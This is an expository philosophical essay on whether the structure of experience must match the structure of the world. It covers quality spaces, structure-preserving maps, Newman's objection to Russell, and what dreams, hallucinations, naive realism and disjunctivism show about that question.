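# Does the structure of experience have to match the structure of the world?

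## What it means for experience to match the world

The structure of experience is the set of relations among experiences, or among the parts of a single experience. For example, orange looks more like red than like green, and one sound can seem to come from the left of another. Philosophers and scientists who study perception disagree about how closely these relations have to follow the relations among things in the environment. They disagree partly because "match" can mean several things.

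The claim that experience has to match the world could mean several things. Suppose a woman asleep in a dark bedroom dreams that she is walking down the street where she grew up. The bakery stands to the left of the chemist's, and its red awning looks more like the orange shop sign than like the green door. Her experience does not match the dark room around her. It may match the real street fairly well, though that street is two hundred miles away and the bakery closed years ago. The likeness of the dreamed red to the dreamed orange may also correspond to some relation between the surfaces that look red and orange to her when she is awake. And perhaps she can dream of shops standing side by side only because she, or her ancestors, lived among objects arranged in space. The dream is a clear counterexample only to the claim that experience has to match the scene around the person having it.

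### Qualia and their two kinds of structure

Seeing a turquoise paint sample feels different from seeing a dull brown one. Philosophers call these felt aspects of experience "qualia". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* (revised 2025), Michael Tye separates this broad use of the word from narrower ones. In one narrower sense, qualia are intrinsic features of an experience that represent nothing and that alone determine what the experience is like. Some philosophers reserve the word for properties that are also nonphysical and impossible to put into words, and people who deny that qualia exist often have only these in mind. The broad use is enough for asking about structure. Using the word this way also doesn't commit us to sense-data, the inner objects that some philosophers once thought we perceive instead of outer ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,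 the word had largely lost that association by the second half of the twentieth century.

Qualia are related by similarity and by layout. Similarity relates different experiences, as when red seems closer to orange than to blue. Layout relates the parts of one experience at one moment, as when the bakery seems left of the chemist's. Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) call these relations "inter-phenomenal" and "intra-phenomenal", respectively, in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*.

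Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, analyse layout in detail. They work within integrated information theory, which identifies each experience with a structure of causes and effects in its physical basis, but one can use their description without accepting the theory. They break down the felt extendedness of visual space into regions, or "spots". A spot includes smaller spots and lies within larger ones. Neighbouring spots overlap in a region that is itself a spot, and two overlapping spots join into a further spot that contains both and nothing else. If spots did not include other spots, a region would feel like a point, and if they did not join, the visual field would feel broken up. Colours have no such arrangement of their own. Grasso and colleagues suggest that without spatial structure to separate them, colours would all lie on top of one another,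 rather as smells do.

It is less clear whether similarity is part of any single experience. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, suggest that experience may be like the mercury in a thermometer. Its possible levels form an ordered system, but the level at noon does not represent its own relation to the level at midnight. In that case, people feel colour relations only among the colours they are experiencing at the time. Alternatively, experience may be like the blue dot on a phone's map, which represents where the user is relative to everything else on the map. In that case, a change in a remote part of colour space would alter what it is like to see red, and an animal whose only possible experience was one flash of light would see no specific colour in it.

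Either way, the two kinds of structure have to be compared with the world differently. One can compare the layout of an experience with a single scene, but testing similarity relations properly requires comparing a range of experiences with a range of worldly properties.

### How to build a quality space

A quality space is a map of experiences of one kind, such as colours, in which experiences that seem more alike are closer together. It is built from people's judgments of similarity. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, the psychologist Gösta Ekman's classic colour data come from 31 people who rated pairs of 14 colours from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). The colours, which form 91 possible pairs, ranged in wavelength from 434 to 674 nanometres.

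Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. The procedure starts with one point for each colour, compares the distances between the points with the judgments, and shifts the points until no further shift improves the fit. The non-metric version uses only the order of the judgments, so if people find red more like orange than like blue, the red point should lie nearer to the orange point than to the blue. The judgments also determine how many dimensions the map needs. If red and orange differ by 1 unit, orange and yellow by 1, and red and yellow by 2, three points on a line fit the judgments exactly. If every pair differed by 1, the points would have to form a triangle, which needs two dimensions.

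*The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* (2025) gives average similarity ratings for all 28 pairs of eight coloured stimuli. Stimuli 5 and 7 averaged 7.66, while stimuli 2 and 7 averaged 2.36, so a good map has to put 7 much closer to 5 than to 2. A two-dimensional map with ordinary straight-line distances fitted the ratings almost perfectly. Its "stress", a measure of misfit, was 0.04, compared with 3.19 for a map with distances measured along a grid, like a route along city blocks.

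A map that fits well may still have features that experience lacks. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, examines the philosopher Austen Clark's method for such features. Clark first groups stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, either directly or by comparing each of them with all the others, and counts each group as one quality. The person then judges which of two qualities is more like a reference quality. Kleiner thinks the structure up to this point rests largely on what the person experiences. Multidimensional scaling then adds exact distances and infinitely many points that nobody tested, and Kleiner finds no justification for this step except mathematical convenience.

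The map can also hide irregularities in the judgments. Distances on a map are the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues point out that similarity judgments of colours, faces and objects often break these rules. For example, people may find one item more like a second than the second is like the first.

Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, doubt that such maps reveal anything about qualia in particular. They were replying to Moriguchi and colleagues, who had compared colour-similarity ratings from children and adults and concluded that the two groups' "qualia structures" were alike, with subtle developmental changes. Bosten and Franklin reproduced the apparent changes by adding noise to adults' ratings, including random answers for 20 per cent of the pairs for simulated three-year-olds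 and 5 per cent for simulated twelve-year-olds. That result bears mainly on child development, but they also argue more generally that similarity ratings cannot isolate the processes specific to experience, because models of basic colour signals from early stages of vision already account well for the maps. Colour experience could still have the structure that the maps display, since it presumably depends on those early signals, but ratings alone cannot show at which stage the structure arises.

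### World, brain and experience

A comparison in this debate can involve any two of three structures: the physical properties of objects and light, how similar patterns of brain activity are, and how similar experiences seem. Fleming and Shea treat each as the source of a separate table of similarities, which researchers can compute from stimulus features such as contrast, from neural recordings, and from people's judgments, respectively.

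A brain area can carry information about colour without sharing the structure of colour experience. Researchers can work out which colour a person is viewing from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and from activity in V4, a later area. But Fleming and Shea report that the relations among activity patterns reflect the colour quality space only in V4. A match between V4 and experience doesn't show whether either matches the surfaces and lights in the world.

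### Structure-preserving maps

A structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, is a rule that pairs each item of one set with an item of another so that related items stay related. Suppose a person dips a hand into three bowls of water at 20, 25 and 40 °C and rates how warm they feel at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Pairing each temperature with its rating preserves order, because the hotter of any two bowls also felt warmer. Each rating also belongs to exactly one bowl, so the pairing can be reversed, and order is still preserved because a higher rating always belongs to a hotter bowl. A one-to-one map that preserves structure in both directions is an isomorphism.

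The same map does not preserve ratios, either of temperature differences or of the temperatures themselves. The step from 25 to 40 degrees is three times the step from 20 to 25, yet the two steps in rated warmth are equal. On the absolute scale, the hottest bowl is only about 7 per cent hotter than the coolest, but its rating is four times as high. Whether felt warmth matches temperature therefore depends on which relation the match is supposed to preserve.

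Now suppose the person cannot tell the two cooler bowls apart and rates both 3. The ratings still preserve the relation "at least as warm as" between the temperatures. But a rating of 3 no longer identifies a single bowl, so the map is a homomorphism and not an isomorphism. Ordinary perception loses detail this way all the time, so an isomorphism between world and experience is usually too strict a requirement.

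Kleiner adds the condition that both structures must be given before anyone looks for a map between them. If one side has no structure of its own, we can take any pairing and define that side's relations so that the pairing preserves them, which makes the claim that a map exists empty. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

When both structures are given, relations alone can sometimes show which items correspond. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) took colour-similarity judgments from different groups of people and had an algorithm pair up the colours without assuming that one group's red corresponds to another's. The algorithm matched red with red between groups with typical colour vision, but the judgments of colour-blind participants did not align with theirs. These results concern groups,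 and the team cautioned in a University of Tokyo press release that they could not say anything about individual differences. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) note that two experiences must have the same relations to be the same, but that having the same relations is not direct proof, so even a perfect alignment between two people would not settle whether their experiences are the same.

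### Structures of experience and structures that only describe it

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, offer a way to approach questions such as whether the felt warmth of the three bowls rose in equal steps, as the ratings did. They begin with the standard they think earlier work relies on, which counts a mathematical structure as a structure of experience if its items correspond to aspects of experience and its axioms hold. This is too easy to satisfy. One can give any set of colour qualities a discrete topology, which in effect treats every quality as separate from every other, or split the set into two halves and build a different topology from those. The two topologies are incompatible, yet both meet the standard without anyone having to examine an experience. Multiplying every distance in a quality space by the same positive number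 also produces a new structure that meets it. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that the old standard establishes only that a structure *describes* experience, which is a weaker claim than that it is a structure of experience.

Kleiner and Ludwig's own definition also requires that, for each relation in the structure, something in experience changes under exactly those changes of experience that fail to preserve the relation. Their example uses three colour chips, one of them a fixed reference. The left chip looks less like the reference than the right chip does, and this difference is itself part of the experience. If the two chips swap colours, the order between them breaks, and the viewer no longer experiences the left chip as less similar. If both chips get new colours that keep the left one less similar, the order and the experience both remain. The ordering of colours by their likeness to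 the reference is therefore a structure of colour experience. The example assumes that this ordering is transitive, which Kleiner and Ludwig leave for experiments to settle. They argue that the layout of the visual field also qualifies, because its regions overlap and combine into further regions, and people experience the positions within a region as unified.

Exact distances between experiences are harder to justify. Kleiner observes that people do not experience two colours as being a certain number of steps apart. Felt warmth may have no ratios either, and the equal steps from 2 to 5 to 8 in the ratings of the bowls may come from the rating scale. If so, the bowls do not show that felt warmth distorts the ratios of the temperature steps. The same doubt applies to any reported match or mismatch between experience and the world, which is a reason to trust findings about order more than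 findings about distance.

### Three kinds of match

An experience has a *momentary match* when its layout and contents correspond to the scene present at that moment. Single episodes of hallucination or illusion count against the claim that experience must match the world in this way. In a hallucination, a person has an experience that seems perceptual but perceives no suitable object. In an illusion, the person perceives an object, but it seems different from how it is. Veridical experience, in which things are as they seem, has a momentary match more or less by definition. A match can also be a fluke, as when someone hallucinates a cup on a table while a cup just like it stands there, hidden from view.

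A *match between spaces* holds when the relations among possible experiences correspond to relations among the properties in the world that normally cause them. In the example of the bowls, the experiences matched the properties in their order. A match concerns the whole range of experiences and their usual causes, so a single dream or hallucination is not evidence against it. It would be evidence against a match if ordinary perceivers, in good conditions, systematically had similar experiences in response to very different properties. Colour and smell both provide possible examples. Defenders of a match can always look for another property that fits the experiences better, such as the way a surface reflects light instead of the wavelength that reaches the eye. Their claim is therefore testable only if they name the property and the relation in advance.

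Experience has an *inherited match* if the world shaped its structure through evolution or learning, whatever is present now. Evidence against an inherited match would have to point to some other source for the structure. For example, the structure might develop in the same way however much one alters an animal's surroundings, and follow from how brains grow without ever having helped the animal's ancestors deal with theirs. An inherited match can exist without a match between spaces, and vice versa. Natural selection could have favoured similarities that are useful to feel but that correspond to no similarity in the objects. A structure could also happen to fit properties that had no part in forming it.

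The woman who dreams of her old street has no momentary match. She may well have both of the others.

### How strong is the "must"?

The claim that experience must match the world can also vary in strength. It might be true by definition, so that anyone who denied it would be misusing words. It might be necessary because of what experience is, just as water, on a common view, had to be H₂O, even though people could not learn this from the definition of "water". Or the match might only be reliable, meaning that evolved and trained systems usually develop it but could have lacked it.

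Philosophers make similar distinctions when they argue about zombies, imaginary beings that duplicate a person molecule for molecule but have no experiences. Tye explains in the Stanford entry that those who use the example do not normally suppose that the laws of nature allow zombies. They hold that zombies are imaginable and infer that they are metaphysically possible. One physicalist reply grants that the description of a zombie contains no obvious contradiction but denies that anything could fit it.

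The claim that experience must match the world can mean that the match holds by definition, that the nature of experience requires it, or that it holds reliably, and each version needs its own kind of evidence. A coherent story about a creature whose colour experiences are thoroughly scrambled relative to the surfaces it sees would refute the first version. It would not refute the second, because a coherent story can still describe something impossible. Nor would it count against the third, which has to be tested by counting how often the match fails in real animals, people and trained networks.

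People dream of streets while lying in dark rooms, so experience does not have to match the world at the time, by definition or otherwise. Actual cases like this are stronger evidence of what is possible than imagined ones, because whatever happens is possible. Experience could still normally match the world when people are awake, in daylight, with their eyes open.

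## When a match of structure carries information

Saying that waking experience normally matches the world is informative only if the match could have failed. This condition is hard to meet if "match" means only that two things share a structure, because almost anything then matches almost anything else.

### Signs that preserve order

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in *The Facts in Perception* (1878) that sensations are signs of their causes, not images of them. An image has to resemble its object in some way, as a statue has the shape of its sitter, but a sign need not resemble its object at all. Helmholtz built on the work of Johannes Müller, who had shown that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is excited. Light, an electric current and pressure on the eyeball all produce sensations of light when they excite the optic nerve. The same vibrations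 can also produce different sensations, light in the eye and heat in the skin.

Signs can still be informative if the same cause, in the same circumstances, always produces the same sign. Different signs in the same circumstances must then come from different causes. If a kind of berry develops a red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, people will find that red berries of that kind taste sweet, even if neither the sensation of red nor the sensation of sweetness resembles anything in the berry. On this view, sensations preserve the lawful order of events, meaning which things occur together and what follows what.

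Half a century later, Bertrand Russell stated a similar limit more precisely in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He assumed that differences between percepts, the things we are aware of in perception, imply differences between the stimuli that cause them. Someone who hears notes of several pitches may therefore infer that the stimuli form a series in some respect that corresponds to pitch, but not what that respect is. Likewise, we may use blue's difference from red or yellow in reasoning about the physical world, but not the blueness of blue. Russell concluded that from perception "it is only structure that we can validly infer".

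Russell used "the same structure" to mean an isomorphism, such as the one between an accurate map and the region it shows. He accepted that the isomorphism between perception and the world is only rough. A man half a mile away looks the same whether or not he is frowning, and two glasses of water may look identical even though only one causes typhoid. So a difference in experience is evidence of a difference in the world, but experiences that seem the same may have different causes.

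### Newman's objection

Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, recounts that Max Newman had attended Russell's lectures and helped prepare two chapters of the book. Newman nevertheless thought its central claim was nearly empty. If we know only the structure of the external world, all we can say is that some relation or other gives its contents that structure. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

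Suppose a listener hears four notes and can order them from lowest to highest. Suppose also that there are four objects in the outside world, and we know nothing about them except their number. We can label them a, b, c and d and list them in any order, such as c, a, d, b. Let R be the relation that holds between two objects whenever the first comes earlier in the list. If we pair the lowest note with c, the next with a, the next with d and the highest with b, then one note is lower than another exactly when R holds between their partners. The notes and the objects therefore have the same structure, and we didn't have to examine the objects to establish this. Any of the other 23 possible orders would have worked as well.

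Other structures are just as easy to produce. Russell defines a two-place relation as the class of pairs for which it holds. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs (counting each object paired with itself), so there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, such relations among them. These relations include every structure that a two-place relation can give to four objects. If we are told that the objects have one of these structures, we therefore learn only that there are enough objects.

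In *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, Demopoulos and Friedman explain what this would mean for science. Physicists would only have to discover how many things there are, and every other truth about the unperceived world would follow by logic and set theory. But people need evidence to find out whether matter consists of atoms, so something must be wrong with a theory of knowledge that makes the answer a theorem.

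Russell wrote to Newman in April 1928 that the article had shown his statements to be "either false or trivial". He added that he had always assumed percepts and unperceived events were continuous in space and time. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini, 2018) argues that the letter is missing a crucial "not" and so may not be the plain concession it seems to be, but the objection doesn't depend on how Russell took it.

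Suppose a man with a fever sees four rats in a row on his duvet. There are no rats, but the room contains a lamp, a slipper, a glass and a clock. If we list these objects in any order and pair the leftmost rat with the first object, the next rat with the second, and so on, the hallucination has the same structure as the contents of the room. The same method would match the rats to four moons of Jupiter. If any relation is allowed, the claim that the structure of experience must match the structure of the world is true even of dreams and hallucinations, because it rules nothing out.

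### Natural relations

Newman considered the reply that a relation made up by writing a list is not a genuine relation. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and asked whether requiring a "real" relation would help. In his example, four events are named a, α, β and γ, and the structure links a to each of the others but does not link the others to one another. The relation "named by letters from different alphabets" has exactly this pattern. It is real in Newman's sense because it isn't just a list, but it is hardly the kind of relation that people who make this reply have in mind.

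The defender could exclude these relations as unimportant, but Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all we know about them is which things they connect. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met a similar problem in 1928. To solve it, he treated the class of "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that people can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman agree with Newman and reject the idea that this concept belongs to logic.

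This is mainly a problem for someone who, like Russell, claims to know nothing about the external world except its structure. A psychologist who wants to compare pitch with the frequency of vibration can name frequency directly. Newman acknowledged that a statement about structure is informative when it concerns a given, definite relation.

Even if we name a natural relation, the hallucinated rats can still match the room. Weight is a natural relation, and the lamp, the slipper, the glass and the clock presumably differ in weight. If we pair the leftmost rat with the lightest object, the next rat with the next lightest, and so on, the hallucination matches the room again. A more intricate layout would be harder to match this way, but a simple row can always be matched if we are free to choose which rat goes with which object.

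### Causal links

A causal requirement removes that freedom, because each part of an experience must be paired with whatever causes it. The lamp and the slipper did not cause the rats, so the rats cannot be paired with them.

Russell's treatment of dreams and hallucinations depends on connections of this kind. When several people look at a table, their percepts belong to a group of events arranged around the place where the table is. Russell called a perception more "objective" the more correct the inferences it supports about other events in its group. On his account, dreams and hallucinations belong to no such group, so they have no objectivity, however orderly they are. Helmholtz had also seen that order within an experience is not enough. We may dream of climbing into a boat, pushing off and watching the surroundings slide past as we would expect. He wrote that if everything in a dream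 followed the laws of nature, the dream would differ from waking life only in that the dreamer could be woken.

Newman warned that the word "causal" does not solve the problem by itself. If "causally continuous" just means "related in whatever way gives the world its structure", the objection still applies. If we understand the phrase independently, we know something about the world besides its structure. Newman thought Russell had to accept this and admit that we directly grasp what it is for two unperceived events to be near each other in space and time. But in a letter to Russell that May, he doubted that this idea was clear enough without further examination.

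A causal link also leaves the choice of relation open. If four tuning forks cause the four notes, we know which fork goes with which note. But we can still list the forks in the order of their notes and call that order R, which guarantees a match. The claim that the two orders match could turn out false only if we also name the relation in advance, for example by predicting that forks with higher notes vibrate faster.

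Another choice is whether to compare the experience with its actual or its usual causes. The actual causes of the hallucinated rats are events in the man's brain, which have relations of their own. But the usual cause of seeming to see a rat on the left is a rat on the left. Usual causes are the better choice because they keep the comparison on the scene that the experience seems to present. They also let the hallucinated cup count as a match for the real one hidden in the same place, even though the real cup did not cause the experience.

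### Usefulness

Some philosophers require instead that a creature or machine be able to use the match to succeed at something. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, counts Nicholas Shea among them. In Shea's definition, as Artiga reports it, a structural correspondence exists when a function f pairs internal states with things in the world so that

V(x, y) if and only if H(f(x), f(y)),

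where V is a relation between the internal states x and y, and H is a relation between the things paired with them. This condition alone is open to Newman's objection, since V and H could be any relations at all. The requirement of use is supposed to exclude the idle ones.

How many structural correspondences the requirement of use excludes depends on what counts as use. Artiga discusses crickets that have evolved hearing organs sensitive to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in such an organ is "on" when there is ultrasound and "off" when there is not. We can easily find a relation between the two states, such as one firing rate being 50 times the other, and pair it with a relation between the two kinds of sound. The cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right moments. On a loose reading of "use", the cricket has used a structural correspondence, even though the ratio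 of the firing rates doesn't help it escape.

On a stricter reading, the relations themselves have to be useful. A traveller going from Paris to Berlin uses the distances between dots on a map, as well as the fact that each dot stands for a city. The cricket's cell fails this test, as does the arbitrary pairing of rats with furniture, which is no use to the man. Artiga doubts that even the stricter readings pick out the special class of representations their defenders want.

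The requirement that a match be useful fits perceptual abilities better than single experiences. People can reach for cups and walk through doorways because the layout they see corresponds to the actual layout. Having a dream doesn't show that they lack this ability. A patient who lies awake watching nurses pass has an experience that matches the ward, even if she makes no use of what she sees. Usefulness can help explain why a match evolved or why it matters, but it cannot determine whether a particular experience matches the present scene.

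### Relations in space and time

Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, follows the suggestion in Russell's letter and describes a "Newman problem of the brain". The sense organs turn light, pressure and chemicals alike into nerve impulses, so the brain seems to receive a pattern of relations with no indication of which relations in the world it stands for. Similarly, if we know only that some objects are ordered by ">", the sign might mean "older than" or "more jealous than".

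Lyre argues that relations in space and time can pass into the nervous system unchanged, because nerve cells are themselves in space and time. Two taps at different places on the arm excite different nerve fibres, and the order of the taps becomes the order of the impulses. The mechanical force is lost on the way, but the separation and the sequence can survive. Overlap between the senses then ties other qualities to this framework. For example, a person can see a black surface in the sun and feel that it is hot.

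The case for time seems stronger than for space. In the same letter to Russell, Newman wrote that he could directly grasp what it is for unperceived things to happen in succession, but that his idea of spatial separation came from qualities of his percepts. Helmholtz held that signals from different points on the retina need only differ, and that people can learn which difference stands for which place by moving their eyes. He cited observations of people blind from youth who, after surgery gave them sight, could not tell a circle from a square by eye until they had touched the shapes. If Helmholtz was right, the distance between two nerve fibres is not enough by itself for a person to know that two taps were apart.

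We can use spatial relations to test a match without settling that dispute. If the rats are in a row from left to right, their partners must be too. But the lamp, the slipper, the glass and the clock may also stand in a row from left to right, and then the hallucination matches again. Space and time determine which relation has to match, but they don't determine which object each rat is paired with, so something else has to.

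### A claim that dreams could refute

None of the four repairs is enough alone, but combining a causal link with relations named in advance produces a claim that could turn out to be false. The claim pairs each experience, or each part of one, with what usually causes it in waking perception. It also specifies, before anyone checks, which relation among experiences should correspond to which relation among their causes. These relations do not have to be spatial or temporal. For example, relations among pitches can correspond to relations among sound frequencies.

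A momentary match requires the usual causes to be present and to stand in the specified relations. A match between spaces requires that whenever two experiences stand in the specified relation, their usual causes stand in the corresponding one. Some loss of detail is allowed, so two notes that sound the same may still differ in frequency. Helmholtz's account of the berries already comes close to this, because it links each sensation to a kind of cause and specifies occurring together as the relation.

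The claim assumes that people can find out what causes their experiences, such as by measuring how fast a tuning fork vibrates. Anyone who says we know only structure still has to answer Newman's objection. Helmholtz thought nobody could refute the idea that life is a dream, but he accepted the material world as the simplest hypothesis and an exceptionally well-tested one.

Given that hypothesis, the dream of the old street refutes the claim of a momentary match but is not evidence against the claim about pitch. To refute that claim, one would have to find wide-awake people with healthy ears who regularly heard slower vibrations as higher notes.

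## The argument from dreams and hallucinations, and the replies

Dreams and hallucinations refute the claim that every experience matches the scene around the person having it. Some people think they also refute any claim that experience has to match the world. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Some dreams and hallucinations have the same kind of structure as veridical experience.
2. In some of these cases, nothing present has that structure.
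3. So the structure of an experience does not depend on a match with the present scene.
4. So the structure of experience need not match the world at all.

The dream of the old street supports the first premise, since the bakery seems to stand to the left of the chemist's just as it would in waking life. Waking hallucinations support it too. In *Hallucination and Its Objects*, Byrne and Manzotti (2022) quote an account that Christoph Friedrich Nicolai, a Berlin bookseller, gave to the city's Royal Society in 1799. He said he had once seen the figure of a dead person standing ten paces away. He pointed at it and asked his wife, who was sitting beside him, whether she saw it. She saw nothing, but he still saw the figure, which stayed for seven or eight minutes.

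Because of Newman's objection, the second premise has to mean that the usual causes of such an experience are absent, or are not arranged as they seem to be. For example, there was no dead person ten paces from Nicolai, and no bakery in the dark bedroom. On this reading, both premises look true, and the conclusion about the present scene follows.

### The gap in the last step

The final conclusion does not follow. Suppose a magnetic clasp makes a hiker's compass show that she is walking east when she is walking north. The compass has lost its momentary match, since the reading is wrong. It has kept its match between spaces, because north-east still lies between north and east on the dial, as it does among the directions themselves. It has also kept its inherited match, because the dial has this layout as a result of its maker copying it from the directions.

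The dreamer of the old street may be in the same position. The final conclusion also requires the premise that if an experience can have its structure without a matching scene, its structure does not depend on the world in any other way.

Part of this premise would follow from internalism about experience, the view that what an experience is like depends only on what goes on inside the subject. If internalism is true, the same brain activity would produce the same dream in someone who had never seen a street, so the nature of experience does not require a match. But brains might still develop the right kind of activity only through contact with the world, in which case experience would match the world reliably. Ordinary dreams also don't establish internalism. The woman who dreams of her old street spent years walking along it, and her dream doesn't show whether she could have had it without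 having seen the street. Answering that question requires a different case, such as a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat.

The argument therefore fails as it stands, even if both premises are true. Many philosophers also reject one of the premises, some in order to defend a much closer tie between experience and the world than the one between the compass and the directions.

### Are dreams experiences?

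In the 1950s the philosopher Norman Malcolm denied that dreams are experiences at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), he thought it logically impossible for a person to be sound asleep and in any state of consciousness. He argued that a man who had certain thoughts and feelings in a dream need not have had them while asleep, just as a man who climbed a mountain in a dream did not climb one while asleep. For Malcolm, the only criterion for whether someone dreamed is what the person says on waking. If he was right, the sleeping woman had no experience that could fail to match her bedroom.

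Thomas Nagel replied that Malcolm had at most made an observation about how we use the word "experience". It doesn't follow that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream. Whatever does go on might have a structure, and we could ask the same questions about it even if we didn't call it "experience".

In 1976, Daniel Dennett suggested that the brain might put a dream into memory at the moment of waking, like inserting a cassette with a story already on it. The person would then experience remembering the dream without having experienced it during sleep. People would give the same reports either way, so Dennett concluded that reports alone cannot settle whether we experience dreams while asleep.

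A dream that Alfred Maury described in 1861 seems to fit this theory. Maury dreamed a long story about the French Revolution that ended with his own execution, and he woke to find that the headboard of his bed had fallen on his neck. The story seemed to lead up to the guillotine, yet he could not have known in advance that the headboard would fall. The timing is not puzzling if the whole story entered his memory as he woke.

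Researchers now have evidence about dreams besides what people remember. Some sleepers know they are dreaming and can move their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand, such as right-left-right-left, which researchers record as they sleep. When dreamers use these signals to mark the start and end of an action, some dreamed actions take slightly longer than the same actions do in waking life. On Dennett's theory, they should take no time at all. Other sleepers lack the near-paralysis that normally accompanies vivid dreaming. They make running or fighting movements in bed, and the dreams they later report often fit what they did. These dreamers are unusual, but it would be odd if only they had experiences in their sleep. According to the encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers tend to agree that dreams are experiences.

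Others accept that dreams are experiences but class them with daydreams instead of hallucinations. Colin McGinn points to several differences between images and percepts, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. What we see is full of detail, while images have gaps. We can learn something new by looking, but not by imagining. We can also call up images at will. This last difference seems to count against McGinn, because most dreams happen to people without their choosing. He and Jonathan Ichikawa reply that dreamers create their dreams without being aware of it, and Ichikawa adds that some people do learn to steer their dreams.

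Treating dreams as imaginings does little to defend the claim that structured experience requires a matching structure in the world. A person can imagine a bakery to the left of a chemist's when nothing present has that layout. At most, the structure of dreams would be less determinate than that of waking experience. For example, the dreamed awning might be red without being any particular shade. Neither this view nor Malcolm's helps with Nicolai's hallucinations, because he was awake.

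### Naive realism and disjunctivism

If naive realism is true, the momentary match between experience and the world is as close as it could be, because the perceived objects and their properties constitute what veridical experience is like. Byrne and Manzotti give the example of seeing a yellow pad and a blue pencil on a desk. If the two exchanged colours, the scene would look different despite containing the same objects and colours, so what the experience is like depends on which object has which colour. Similarly, when someone stands in the street and sees the bakery to the left of the chemist's, the arrangement of the shops is itself part of the experience, and there is no second arrangement in the mind that corresponds to it.

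Naive realism says that when someone sees a street, the street itself is part of her experience. It can't be part of a dream, because the street is not there. So if dreaming of the street and seeing it are the same kind of experience, naive realism is false. Disjunctivists deny that they are the same kind. They say that a person who seems to see a street either sees one or is in some other kind of state, which she may be unable to tell apart from seeing one.

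The main objection is the "screening-off argument", which Stoneham (2017) sets out in *Dreaming, Phenomenal Character, and Acquaintance*. For any case of seeing a bakery, there could be a hallucination that feels the same and has the same immediate cause in the nervous system. That cause is enough to explain what the hallucination is like. It is also present when the person sees a real bakery, so it should be enough to explain what that experience is like too. The bakery, an earlier cause, then adds nothing to the explanation.

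M. G. F. Martin has given the best-known answer. He holds that hallucinating a yellow pad is just being in a situation that one can't tell apart, by reflecting on one's experience, from seeing a yellow pad, and that we can say nothing more basic about what the hallucination is like. Raleigh (2014) explains in *A New Approach to ‘Perfect’ Hallucinations* that seeing a yellow pad also meets this condition, since it is trivially indistinguishable from itself, and that Martin accepts that the same brain activity brings about the condition in both cases. But the condition can't explain perception, because we have to mention perception to define it.

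Animals are a problem for Martin's account. A dog presumably can't reflect on its experience, so it can't know by reflection that it is not seeing a yellow pad, a lavender bush, a bakery or anything else. On a simple reading of the account, a hallucinating dog would therefore be having every possible visual experience at once. Martin has replied at length, but Byrne and Manzotti think there is still plenty of room for dispute.

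William Fish avoids the problem by denying that hallucinations have any felt character. On his view, a person who hallucinates a yellow pad only acquires the beliefs and judgments that seeing one would have produced. Byrne and Manzotti object that this makes hallucination too much like a rare condition in which people who have lost their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Hallucinations have many features of perception that mere beliefs lack.

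Stoneham gives a similar reply for dreams. He reports that most people seem to dream at least four to six times a night, so if contact with objects explains only what veridical experience is like, much of mental life is left unexplained. He therefore prefers to deny that dreaming has a felt character, and he argues that no evidence independent of theory shows that it does. But his view is hard to reconcile with sleepers who signal with their eyes at planned points in a dream, because they seem to be reporting what is happening to them at the time.

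If disjunctivism survives these objections, the layout of a veridical experience has to match the scene because it *is* the layout of the scene. The layout of a hallucination only has to be one that the person can't distinguish from the layout of some possible scene, which need not exist. Disjunctivists can thus keep a necessary momentary match for perception, but not for dreams and hallucinations.

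### Could a hallucination be a perception of something else?

Raleigh proposes a different defence of naive realism. The usual argument against it is that hallucinations are not relations to anything outside the subject, and perceptions are the same kind of experience as hallucinations, so perceptions are not relations to anything outside the subject either. But we can instead start from the premise that perceptions are relations to outside things. If hallucinations are the same kind of experience, then they are relations to outside things too. The premise that they are the same kind doesn't favour one conclusion over the other.

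Raleigh does not extend this to ordinary dreams and hallucinations, which he accepts are not relations to anything outside. He argues that they give little reason to doubt naive realism because they do not reproduce the exact brain activity of perception. The threat comes from "perfect" hallucinations, which reproduce it by definition but remain purely hypothetical.

Suppose scientists disconnect a man's optic nerves from his eyes and attach them to a machine that makes him seem to see a lemon. Our eyes normally jump about three times a second, and if the eyes and the image were held completely still, the scene would fade from view. The machine therefore has to monitor the signals the man's brain sends to his eye muscles and adjust its output to fit, rather than just play a recording. When he tries to look left, the view shifts left. One user might look over the lemon from end to end and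 another from top to bottom, and they would still agree about how it looked. Raleigh suggests that both would be exploring a stable structure inside the machine, and that this structure would be what they experience.

The machine presumably looks nothing like a lemon. Raleigh compares the case to "Magic Eye" pictures, which look like random coloured dots until the viewer relaxes their focus in the right way and a three-dimensional shape appears. The viewer is seeing the picture in an unusual way, not hallucinating the shape. Similarly, someone wired up to the machine could be perceiving part of it in an extremely unusual way.

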